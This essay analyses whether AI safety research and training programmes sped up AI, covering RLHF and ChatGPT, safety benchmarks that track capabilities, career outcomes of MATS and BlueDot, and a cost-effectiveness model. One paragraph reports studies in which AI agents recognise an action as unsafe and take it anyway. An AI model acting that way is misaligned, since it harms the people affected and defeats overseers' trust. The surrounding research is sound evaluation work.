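AI spending has since grown a lot. According to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the four companies' planned capital spending is 77% higher than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. These figures include warehouses and ordinary computing but leave out salaries and start-ups, so they aren't directly comparable with Habryka's total.

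If ChatGPT still accounted for 2–5% of spending, it would have added $8–21 billion in 2025 and $15–36 billion in 2026. By Christiano's estimate, that would still speed up AI by only one to two weeks, because the percentage is the same. If ChatGPT instead added a fixed $10 billion a year, its share would have fallen to 2.4% in 2025 and 1.4% in 2026.

Christiano suggested a better approach, asking how much investment ChatGPT moved forward and by how long. The table below assumes that without ChatGPT, the same boom would have started later, with spending still growing 77% a year. It also assumes that transformative AI would have been delayed by only half as long as the boom, because the timing of research ideas and chip factories depends only partly on when the boom starts.

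| Delay to the boom without ChatGPT | Spending in 2026 without ChatGPT | Spending credited to ChatGPT | Acceleration of transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | $715 billion | $10 billion | 4–5 days |
| 1 month | $691 billion | $34 billion | 2 weeks |
| 3.5 months | $614 billion | $111 billion | 7–8 weeks |
| 1 year | $410 billion | $315 billion | 6 months |

The 3.5-month delay is the time between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Christiano thought people would probably have noticed the progress in language models by GPT-4's release even if ChatGPT had never existed.

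The table overstates ChatGPT's effect, because the boom didn't depend on it entirely. Investors were already funding language-model companies, and Character.AI had opened its own chatbot to the public two months earlier. If only half of the boom's timing depended on ChatGPT, a delay of 3.5 months implies an acceleration of just under four weeks, the top of Christiano's range. RLHF's share of that is about two weeks if it accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, and under three days if it accounts for a tenth. If the delay is one year and both fractions are one half, RLHF's share is six or seven weeks.

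It seems reasonable to estimate that RLHF sped up transformative AI by a few days to several weeks. The spending figures for 2025 and 2026 make ChatGPT's effect much larger in dollars, but they add little to this estimate because they don't show how long the boom would have taken to start without ChatGPT.

### "Someone else would do it soon"

Even this range assumes that nobody else would have developed RLHF in time for ChatGPT. Christiano thought that someone certainly would have developed it once it mattered commercially, and that Schulman would have built something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because the only other leading laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He also thought that Schulman, who cared about safety, might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI.

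One reader pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have happened anyway too, just like its harm. Christiano answered that when and how people do things matters, even if those things are bound to happen. But he conceded that most of the research he had hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well until models were much larger. He had expected it to work on a small version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and lost less than he had expected.

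*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that before ChatGPT there were few researchers at the frontier and little market pressure on them, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them could go unused for a long time. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it became widely known. Companies then trained their models to reason this way, and the models improved considerably. Conjecture also warns that if every safety researcher dismisses a small acceleration because someone else would cause it anyway, the accelerations add up.

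Conjecture also argues, less convincingly, that a small early advance has large consequences later because AI progress is exponential. But if capabilities double every year, a 1% head start makes transformative AI arrive only about five days sooner, even if that is a decade away. The gap in capabilities grows over that time, but it still amounts to five days of progress. The early advance brings the date forward by more than that only if it also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investors, which Habryka thought had happened with ChatGPT.

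Christiano also defended RLHF with an overhang argument. Without RLHF, he said, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He would much rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because companies that were still spending little could suddenly spend far more. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so time gained in the 2010s was worth less than time gained later. He thought these effects would cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

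Conjecture replied that removing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities faster. It thought extracting every capability as soon as possible was reckless, because nobody knows which capabilities are safe in which model. It also wanted a much higher standard of proof for such arguments, since companies and investors reward people for finding reasons to advance AI, and one group can go ahead even if every other group objects.

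Chain-of-thought prompting partly supports both sides. Companies took a long time to use it, so publicising it earlier would probably have sped up AI. But it was also an overhang, and capabilities rose quickly once companies did use it. Models were then too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the delay did little harm. An equally sudden improvement in a much more powerful model would be more worrying, so the overhang argument is more persuasive for research done close to transformative AI than for research done in 2017.

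### Scaling laws and interpretability

Christiano thought critics had a better argument against safety-minded people's work on training language models than against RLHF. The most important example is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic. They found that ten times as much computing power reduced a model's prediction error by about 11%, and the pattern held over a very wide range. This finding is useful for safety because it helps people anticipate rapid progress. But it also gave companies a reason to pay for that progress, because they could estimate roughly how much their models would improve for the money.

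Other people were finding similar patterns. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had reported predictable improvements in translation, speech recognition and other tasks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). In 2022, DeepMind researchers corrected the 2020 results by showing that companies had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Others would therefore probably have made the discovery anyway. OpenAI was more unusual in its willingness to act on it by training GPT-3, but that decision should be counted as an effect of founding the company, not of safety research.

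Interpretability research has clearly influenced the design of new AI models in at least one case. Anthropic researchers identified *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. The designers of two alternatives to the transformer, H3 in 2022 and its better-known successor Mamba in 2023, then used tasks based on this behaviour to find out what their own models lacked.

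This may have sped up the search for more efficient models, but nearly all of today's language models still use the transformer, so it has probably had little effect on how soon transformative AI arrives, though no one appears to have measured it. Safety researchers worked on RLHF, scaling laws and interpretability, but the three had different effects. RLHF changed what customers could do with a model, scaling laws changed how much companies were willing to spend, and interpretability has so far mostly given engineers ideas.

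### "Safetywashing"

Some of what people call safety research may mostly measure or improve capabilities. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Safetywashing* using benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They combined each model's results on 12 capabilities benchmarks into a single score, weighting the benchmarks to best capture the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results among the 26 chat models. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark.

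A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to look less safe. Capabilities benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
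| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervision of superhuman AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Absence of social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resistance to prompts designed to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely tracked general capabilities. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. They also suspected that some researchers described capabilities work as safety work to please grantmakers. They singled out research on supervising superhuman AI, which they said was popular among effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but attracted little interest elsewhere.

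These correlations show that more capable models get better safety scores, not that safety research makes models more capable. They still matter for the movements' net effect, because if models would have become more truthful anyway as they grew, a team that improves truthfulness scores has achieved less than it appears to. Work on preventing jailbreaks or biological weapons misuse is harder to replace with scale, since making models larger doesn't solve those problems and may make them worse.

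A benchmark that tracks capabilities can also be useful for comparing two methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this, but doubt that people will use such benchmarks only in this way. They note that Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, even though the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities. Ren and colleagues did not study interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

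Another problem, found in later studies, is that safety benchmarks often rank the same models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks. Those for the same capability usually put models in a similar order, but those for the same aspect of safety often did not, and some pairs for bias or for refusing harmful requests had correlations near or below zero. This doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because safety may have more separate parts than capabilities do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and argued that their designers had ignored decades of experience in safety engineering.

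Newer benchmarks test AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and Shang, 2026) ran four of them on up to 22 models. Two of the benchmarks appeared to involve a trade-off when tested with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it vanished with 18 models (0.02). After allowing for general knowledge, the paper found no link between safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. A funder who relied on only one of these benchmarks might choose a different project depending on which one it was.

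*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. Agents also sometimes identified an action as unsafe and still took it. Safety instructions in the prompt usually reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%. If these results hold up, larger models won't make agents safe by default, and safety research on agents is less likely to duplicate what companies would achieve anyway.

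## What training and recruitment programmes do to careers, and how this is measured

Training and recruitment programmes affect AI mainly through the jobs that participants take afterwards. A mathematician who leaves finance to study deception in language models may make AI safer. If she uses the same training to get a job improving the models, she brings transformative AI slightly nearer. Programmes publish a good deal about graduates who went into safety work but very little about those who went into capabilities work.

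### The multiplier argument and its premises

Asya Bergal supports these programmes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, starting from the multiplier argument that recruiting an equally able friend adds another person's whole career to the field. This holds only if the recruit is about as able as the recruiter, would otherwise have done something less useful, and stays in the field. The recruit's work must also reduce risk, which is easy to take for granted.

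Small changes to these premises make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter gives up one year of safety research to bring in one person:

| What the recruit does | Safety work gained |
|---|---|
| Is equally able, would never have joined otherwise and stays 30 years | 30 years |
| The same, but is half as productive | 15 years |
| Is half as productive and leaves after 10 years | 5 years |
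| The same, but would have joined two years later anyway | 1 year |

In the last row, the recruiter would have contributed about as much by doing the research herself. That row is plausible, since 80,000 Hours most often assumes that it brings a career change forward by six months to four years.

Bergal's interviewees describe effects at both ends of this range. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, thinks that having friends in Oxford who worried about AI sped her up by about six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell says he would probably have entered the field anyway, but more slowly. Marius Hobbhahn, however, who founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deception, says the organisation "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", the research fellowship where he developed the idea and met his first colleagues. If a few cases like Apollo account for most of a programme's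 benefit, the effect on a typical recruit is a poor measure of what the programme achieves.

The recruit's previous plans matter too. Neel Nanda nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, so the world probably lost little when he chose AI safety instead. One of Bergal's readers asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch, and said that dozens of people in similar positions seemed to feel pressure to work on AI. Another replied that he knew two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now did exceptional work on AI risk. The multiplier should still count only the difference between the doctors' new work and their old work, and public health work is worth more to most people than another trader's work.

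### Coefficient Giving's surveys

Coefficient Giving has tried to find out how often programmes change careers. In 2020 and 2023 it surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their career without suggesting any answers, and some wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity".

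In 2023, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The most common answers among the 329 respondents were these:

| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" (the survey's own category) | 22 | 7% |
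| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| The Effective Altruism Forum | 11 | 3% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

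Ten other influences, including MATS and the FTX Future Fund, received between five and seven mentions each.

MATS is now one of the team's biggest grantees, yet only six people named it. MATS began in late 2021, and the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Bergal warns against using the table as a guide to what works today. The table also suggests that a fair amount of recruiting happened through books and blogs, since the six writers in it were mentioned 101 times in total, though one person could name several.

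She acknowledges several other weaknesses. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. People answering a funder's survey may also think first of projects the funder supports. She says the team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but the percentages in the table are uncorrected.

The 60% is also the share of people who thought a programme mattered to them, so the share who would never have entered the field without one must be smaller.

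Coefficient Giving surveyed people who seemed to be reducing catastrophic risks or likely to do so. For the question of acceleration, this selection is the survey's worst bias. The sample included some employees of AI companies, but someone who attended a reading group, became excited about AI and now trains larger models had little chance of appearing. For example, a retreat and a bootcamp might each take 200 people and send 50 into safety work. If the retreat's other 150 participants went back to ordinary jobs while the bootcamp's other 150 joined capabilities teams, a survey of people in safety work would still give the two programmes the same rating.

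80,000 Hours accepts that field-building can steer people into harmful work, but thinks good outcomes are much more common. It argues that most programmes simply prompt people to think harder about their careers, that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes them curious. It concedes that people who don't get involved are hard to survey. People who got involved and then moved into capabilities work are just as hard to reach, so 80,000 Hours' impression may partly reflect which former participants stay in touch.

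### Where participants end up

MATS publishes more about its participants than most programmes do. It pairs them with experienced researchers for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

An earlier announcement, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, reported 446 fellows, with about 80% working in AI safety or security and around 10% having co-founded a safety start-up. If the 80% and the equivalent percentage in the later announcement each applied to everyone who had taken part at the time, only about 63% of the 185 people added since would be in such work. This estimate is rough because MATS rounded its percentages, changed the wording of the category and may not count current fellows as alumni. Newer participants have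 also had less time to find jobs.

The 75% combines safety jobs at AI companies, independent research and some policy work. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and small non-profits as employers, but doesn't say how many people went to each or what they do there. It also doesn't describe the other 25%, who could be studying, unemployed, working on something unrelated or building more powerful models.

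One cohort allows a closer look. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers people who stayed on for extra months of funded research:

| Situation in December 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% |
| Studying for a PhD | 22% |
| No job yet | 17% |
| Technical AI safety organisation | 6% |
| Gaining skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% |

Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full time on AI safety, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding. This is evidence against a fast route into the companies, although five months is short and people who do independent research often take a company job later.

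The most direct figure for capabilities jobs comes from a commenter on Bergal's essay, apparently someone at MATS, who wrote that "our alumni" hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. If 75% of the 631 participants work in safety, about 59 work in capabilities. Under the same assumptions that gave 3.7 days for 100 recruits (a workforce of 10,000, half of the recruits being net additions, and four years remaining), 59 people would bring transformative AI forward by about two days, or 11 days if each did the work of five average researchers. Both estimates overstate MATS's effect if some of these people were heading for capabilities jobs before they applied.

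Another commenter defended sending some people into capabilities work on the grounds that the safety field is so small. In their example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers then falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered this much better, even with what they called a very pessimistic assumption that half the people go into capabilities.

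The 500 capabilities researchers also leave less time for safety work, so a better ratio can't settle the matter alone, but the loss is small. Suppose transformative AI is four years away and all 1,000 new researchers, 500 in safety and 500 in capabilities, are net additions. Using the earlier formula with λ at 0.5, the extra capabilities work brings the date about 36 days closer. By then, 1,500 safety researchers would have done about 5,850 years of work, compared with the 4,000 years that 1,000 would have done in the full four years without MATS.

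On these numbers, one extra safety researcher adds as much safety work as about 20 extra capabilities researchers take away. The commenter who gave the 8 to 1 ratio put the break-even point at about 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, but thought 10 "isn't crazy". At any of these ratios, a programme could send many more people into capabilities work than MATS apparently does and still increase total safety research.

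This calculation counts only researchers' time, but governments and the public also need time to prepare, and more safety researchers can't replace that. It also relies on job titles to identify safety work. One reader of Bergal's essay worried that much alignment research makes today's models reliable enough to sell without solving the problem of controlling much smarter systems. Such work, for which RLHF is the obvious precedent, could do more harm than good, yet the ratio would still count it as safety work. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* mention that MATS's co-director, Ryan Kidd, discusses the "blurred line between safety and capabilities work".

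MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The people who answer tend to be engaged and successful, so the results should be treated as an upper bound, according to MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions. Asked how the programme had helped, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A capabilities team would value all of these as much as a safety team would. The survey doesn't show how many alumni joined each kind of team, because its shares for "AI safety org" and "frontier lab" add up to more than 100% in every cohort.

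BlueDot Impact's organisers have followed up one of their courses more carefully. They admitted 342 people to a 2022 course on AI alignment, of whom 18 were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, they counted 123 who worked on it more or less full time, an increase of 105. Of those 105 people, 85 had already wanted to work in the field when they applied, and the organisers thought the course had helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and the organisers believed most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

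The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 for each of those 20 people. It may also have brought the other 85 into the field sooner. If each started six months earlier because of the course, it added about 42 years of work.

These figures are unusually useful because the organisers had recorded people's plans in advance. But OpenAI released ChatGPT between the applications and the follow-up, and it made many people reconsider their careers. Some of the 20 might have turned to AI safety because of ChatGPT alone, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many. The count also leaves out anyone who went into capabilities work.

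To estimate BlueDot's total effect, 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni now in safety jobs about 10% more likely to enter the field, which gives roughly 100 careers. This is slightly more cautious than the organisers' own judgement about 2022, which was 20 of 123, or 16%. Both percentages are guesses about what people would have done without the courses.

Policy programmes publish even less evidence on this question. GovAI says that in 2025 alumni of its programmes went on to places including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, but it gives no numbers. Programmes also can't fully control where participants go. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship trains students to run AI safety groups, but 80,000 Hours reports that most of the fellowship's participants so far have gone into research.

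### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

People can also move into capabilities work from a research institute, and training programmes' figures would not include them. Epoch AI studies trends in AI, such as how fast companies' computing power is growing. It received about $9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2025 three of its staff, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left to found Mechanize, a company that provides training data to help AI replace human workers. Mechanize started with software engineering.

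Leong, a regular writer on the forum, called this "a massive burning of the commons". Forecasting institutes need staff with a range of views so that they don't all make the same mistakes, and they need people in the field to share information with them freely. Leong argued that hiring such a range of staff and getting such information both become harder if staff later use what they learned to profit from speeding up AI. He expected Epoch to find it harder to raise money, though he thought its work was very good. He concluded that an employer should consider what a new hire might do after leaving, because a job gives people skills and standing that they take with them.

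Another commenter replied that Epoch couldn't both hire people with diverse opinions and make sure that none of them would start such a company. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe may sincerely see automating work as good for the world. One of the founders expected AGI to be 30 to 40 years away, and an institute that hired only people who expected it soon would produce forecasts of early AGI. A third commenter thought Epoch could do both, because some people expect AGI late, or have no firm view about when it will come, and still think it too dangerous to rush.

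Barnett defended the company in the same discussion. He doubted that automating software engineering would lead to a runaway improvement in AI, but said he would favour the work even if he expected one. His reason was that people alive today would get better medicine and more wealth sooner, and he saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh those gains. Some commenters suspected that money had influenced the founders' judgement, though one admitted having no way to know.

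Mechanize is good evidence that money given to study AI's risks can support people who later speed AI up, but much weaker evidence of how much sooner transformative AI will arrive as a result. The founders might have started a similar company without working at Epoch, and other companies also sell material for training AI to do office work. Epoch probably helped by giving them time to study automation together and a reputation that investors recognised. If that let them start a year sooner, and their data replaced some that AI companies would have bought elsewhere, transformative AI might arrive sooner by a few days or less. But Epoch is one small institute, and these three departures received attention because the founders announced what they were doing, so there is no similar record of engineers who move quietly from safety groups to capabilities teams.

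### Whether to advise people to join AI companies

Career advisers can influence this flow directly. Several people persuaded Gabriel Wu to join OpenAI's alignment team, and similar conversations have happened throughout the field for years. Those who give this advice mostly argue that cautious people at frontier labs can study the most capable models before release and object when managers want to move too fast.

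Opponents answer that the companies benefit as well. A well-known safety team helps a company recruit people who would otherwise have qualms, and employees who own shares in an AI company have a reason to think well of it. A commenter on Mechanize argued more generally that optimists about AI easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, and that this distorts what a community believes even if everyone is honest. In the discussion of Bergal's essay, one participant hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new employees for the AI companies and called that "a plus not a minus". He thought people did more good by helping others understand AI and what is at stake.

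80,000 Hours has tried to distinguish between roles. In a 2023 review, it described careers at leading AI companies as an important option to consider but warned that some roles could do substantial harm. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, asked the charity to remove OpenAI from its job board entirely because he no longer trusted the company. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, had also lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. But he said that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer, and that 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to roles directly in safety or information security.

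That rule keeps out the most obvious capabilities jobs. It can't prevent someone from taking a safety job and transferring to another team a year later, and it would have allowed the jobs in which researchers developed RLHF. Arnold's proposal would have avoided both problems, but it would also have hidden the jobs that protect OpenAI's models from theft. Those jobs are worth filling even if one distrusts the company, because a thief who steals a model gains years of capabilities work at once.

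If one safety researcher offsets 20 capabilities researchers, as in the calculation above, opponents of this advice can't rebut it by counting the people in each kind of job. Even if half of the people who took safety jobs later switched to capabilities work, the total amount of safety work would still rise. Opponents have to argue that safety teams at AI companies achieve far less than expected for their size, or that the companies gain something more valuable than labour, such as credibility with regulators. Neither is easy to measure, especially from outcome figures that put all of a company's employees in one category.

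### The Center for AI Safety's model

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, made the most detailed attempt to compare programmes. Its paper, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, measures benefits in *quality-adjusted research years*. One such year is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model.

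The model estimates how many of these years each participant will produce over a 60-year career:

**type of researcher × ability × the sum over all years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)**

It then subtracts what the participants would have produced without the programme, and divides by the cost in millions of dollars.

The Center illustrates this with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work from year 2 to year 60. They would study adversarial robustness instead of something of little relevance to safety, which counts as zero. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. Ten students add 11.6, so the programme produces 58 research years per million dollars.

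The full model replaces these simple inputs with estimates from the Center's staff and people who run programmes. It counts a professor as 10 scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. It treats research on *trojans*, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, as 10 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. It also discounts research by 20% for each year in the future, so work done eight years from now counts about a sixth as much as the same work done today.

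| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (secondary school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML safety summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
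| Funding a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The Center's figure of 84 research years from one scientist in one year depends heavily on its weights. It assumes that the scientist is 10 times as able as average and moves from irrelevant research to trojans, which are weighted at 10, and then applies small discounts. Using the same model for professionals, the Center estimates that a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produces 150 research years, or 29,000 per million dollars.

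The Atlas Fellowship did badly mainly because it cost so much per student and its participants were young and would start research later. The Center hadn't discussed its inputs with Atlas's main organisers, and the model leaves out any benefit of Atlas other than technical safety research. The summer course did badly because it only slightly changed what participants later researched.

The time discount also strongly affects the results. Together with allowances for lower productivity and people leaving AI, it cut the estimates for most programmes by a factor of 50 or more. The student group's estimate fell by a factor of only about 20, because some members were already PhD students and would soon do research. The student group ranks first if the discount rate is very high and joint last if it is very low. The Center justifies its 20% discount rate by saying that early researchers have more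 influence on a small, growing field. Someone who thinks safety researchers will learn much more from future models could reasonably prefer later work.

The formula has no term for acceleration. It gives research of little relevance to AI safety a weight of zero, so a graduate who spends her career making models more powerful could count the same as one who leaves AI altogether. The Center could fix this by giving capabilities research a negative weight. If a programme adds 50 research years of safety work and 30 of capabilities work, a weight of −1 for the capabilities work would lower the programme's total from 50 to 20.

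If none of the participants would otherwise have done either kind of work, then at MATS's reported ratio of 8 to 1, the harm would exceed the benefit only if the weight were below −8. The calculation about safety researchers' time suggests a weight closer to −0.05, so leaving out acceleration probably makes little difference to the model's estimates for ordinary graduates. The omission could matter a great deal for the rare graduate who founds an AI company, whose effect has little to do with her own hours of research.

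The Center calls its inputs "first-pass guesses", and its results are hard to compare with other estimates. Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated that AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, cost about $30,000 for each new researcher. In the discussion of *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, someone converted this to 333 research years per million dollars by assuming that a new researcher does 10 quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of work. That is almost the same as the figure for the undergraduate stipends. But with a discount of 20% a year, a whole career of average work on adversarial robustness adds up to less than five such years. The two estimates therefore match only if the Camp's researchers are unusually able or work on subjects at least twice as relevant as adversarial robustness.

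### A better study

A better study would compare the later careers of applicants whom a programme narrowly accepted with those of applicants it narrowly rejected. The two groups should have similar abilities and ambitions, so any difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. MATS has enough applicants to make this possible. According to its admissions analysis, about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, about 600 reached the last stage of selection in its main research track, about 120 received offers and about 63 others went on a waiting list.

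Chance also seems to play a large part in these decisions. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows. A timed coding test predicted who would get in but had almost no relation to those ratings. Mentors rated only people who were admitted, so applications may better predict differences across the whole pool. Still, many decisions close to the cut-off could probably have gone the other way. MATS could make the comparison even stronger by choosing at random among the last few applicants it can't rank.

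One cohort would be enough to detect a large effect on safety careers but not a modest effect on capabilities careers. With invented outcomes for 120 accepted and 63 waitlisted people, the 95% margins of error would be about these:

| Outcome after two years | Accepted | Waitlisted | Difference with one cohort | Difference with five cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 75% | 55% | 20 ± 15 points | 20 ± 6 points |
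| Capabilities work | 8% | 4% | 4 ± 7 points | 4 ± 3 points |

Data from one cohort could easily be too limited to show that a programme had doubled the share of people going into capabilities work. Detecting such an effect would require several programmes to pool their data, or one to collect data for years. Safety fellowships may also keep people out of capabilities work, if those who are turned down take well-paid capabilities jobs instead. Current figures can't show whether this happens, because they cover only people who took part.

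The researchers should publish their measures before they see any results. Otherwise they could choose whichever definition of safety work gives the best percentage, or stop counting when the results suit them. They could commit to recording everyone's main duties after one, three and five years, with separate categories for safety posts at AI companies, capabilities posts, independent research, policy and everything else. People who don't know which applicants were accepted should do the sorting. The researchers should also look for other harms, such as capabilities start-ups, research that companies used to make their products more powerful, and able people who gave up on AI safety after a bad experience.

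Of those who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 569 had applied before and 1,638 had not, according to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*. Some people rejected this year will therefore get in later. The study should keep them in the group they were first assigned to, which will make the programme's effect look smaller but won't bias the comparison in favour of successful people. Other rejected applicants will join a similar fellowship, so the study would measure what MATS adds when other programmes already exist. That helps a funder decide whether to pay for one more, but it doesn't show the combined effect of all the programmes.

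Accepted fellows may also take jobs that rejected applicants would otherwise have got. The gap between the groups would then exaggerate how many people the programme added to the field. Researchers could check for this by asking employers whether they left posts empty and how close their second choice was to the person they hired.

Kidd has argued that MATS participants should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. A study of narrowly rejected applicants would show how many of them do that. Kidd says he would prefer an independent analysis by a capable team to one from the programme or its funder, but thinks the team would need serious expertise in AI safety strategy as well as data science. It would need that expertise to decide, for example, whether a particular job at Anthropic is a safety post.

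Even a well-run study would probably miss the careers with the largest effects. If one participant in 300 founds an important capabilities company, a cohort of 120 has a 67% chance of including no such founder. A study could miss safety founders like Hobbhahn for the same reason. Programmes could supplement the comparison by keeping a shared register of every company former participants start, whatever it does, and investigating each one.

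## Influence on law, company policy and calls to slow down

Some of the people the two movements recruit don't go into research, but advise ministers, draft bills or write the rules that AI companies set for themselves. If a government or a large company acted on their proposals, a few dozen of them could delay transformative AI by more than hundreds of engineers would speed it up. But Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the activists who fear AI have so far only accelerated it, and are on track to do so again.

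Part of this work is paying salaries. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy in Washington. Within about a year, fellows whose salaries it funded were working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two of the most important congressional committees for AI. Think tanks with similar donors write proposals. In July 2023 GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, worked with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on a paper that explored ways to regulate the most capable models, including licensing. The Centre then presented it to the prime minister's AI advisers in Downing Street.

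80,000 Hours credits concern about AI safety with driving export controls, international summits and the creation of government AI institutes in Washington and London. But a job in government only gives someone access to policymakers, and a fellow can spend a year in a senator's office without changing a bill.

### How to trace a decision to its causes

No experiment can show what governments such as Britain's would have done in 2023 without effective altruists. Political scientists use *process tracing* in such cases. They list the rival explanations for a decision, work out what each predicts, and look for evidence that only one of them predicts.

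Failing a *hoop test* rules an explanation out, but passing it adds little support. For example, a cause must come before its effect, so the dates ruled out Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the origin of Musk's worry about AI. A *smoking gun* strongly supports an explanation, but its absence proves little. A private memo in which a minister writes that a certain briefing changed her mind would be nearly conclusive, but most decisions leave no such memo.

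Most evidence falls in between. Its strength depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than under another:

**odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability if B is true)**

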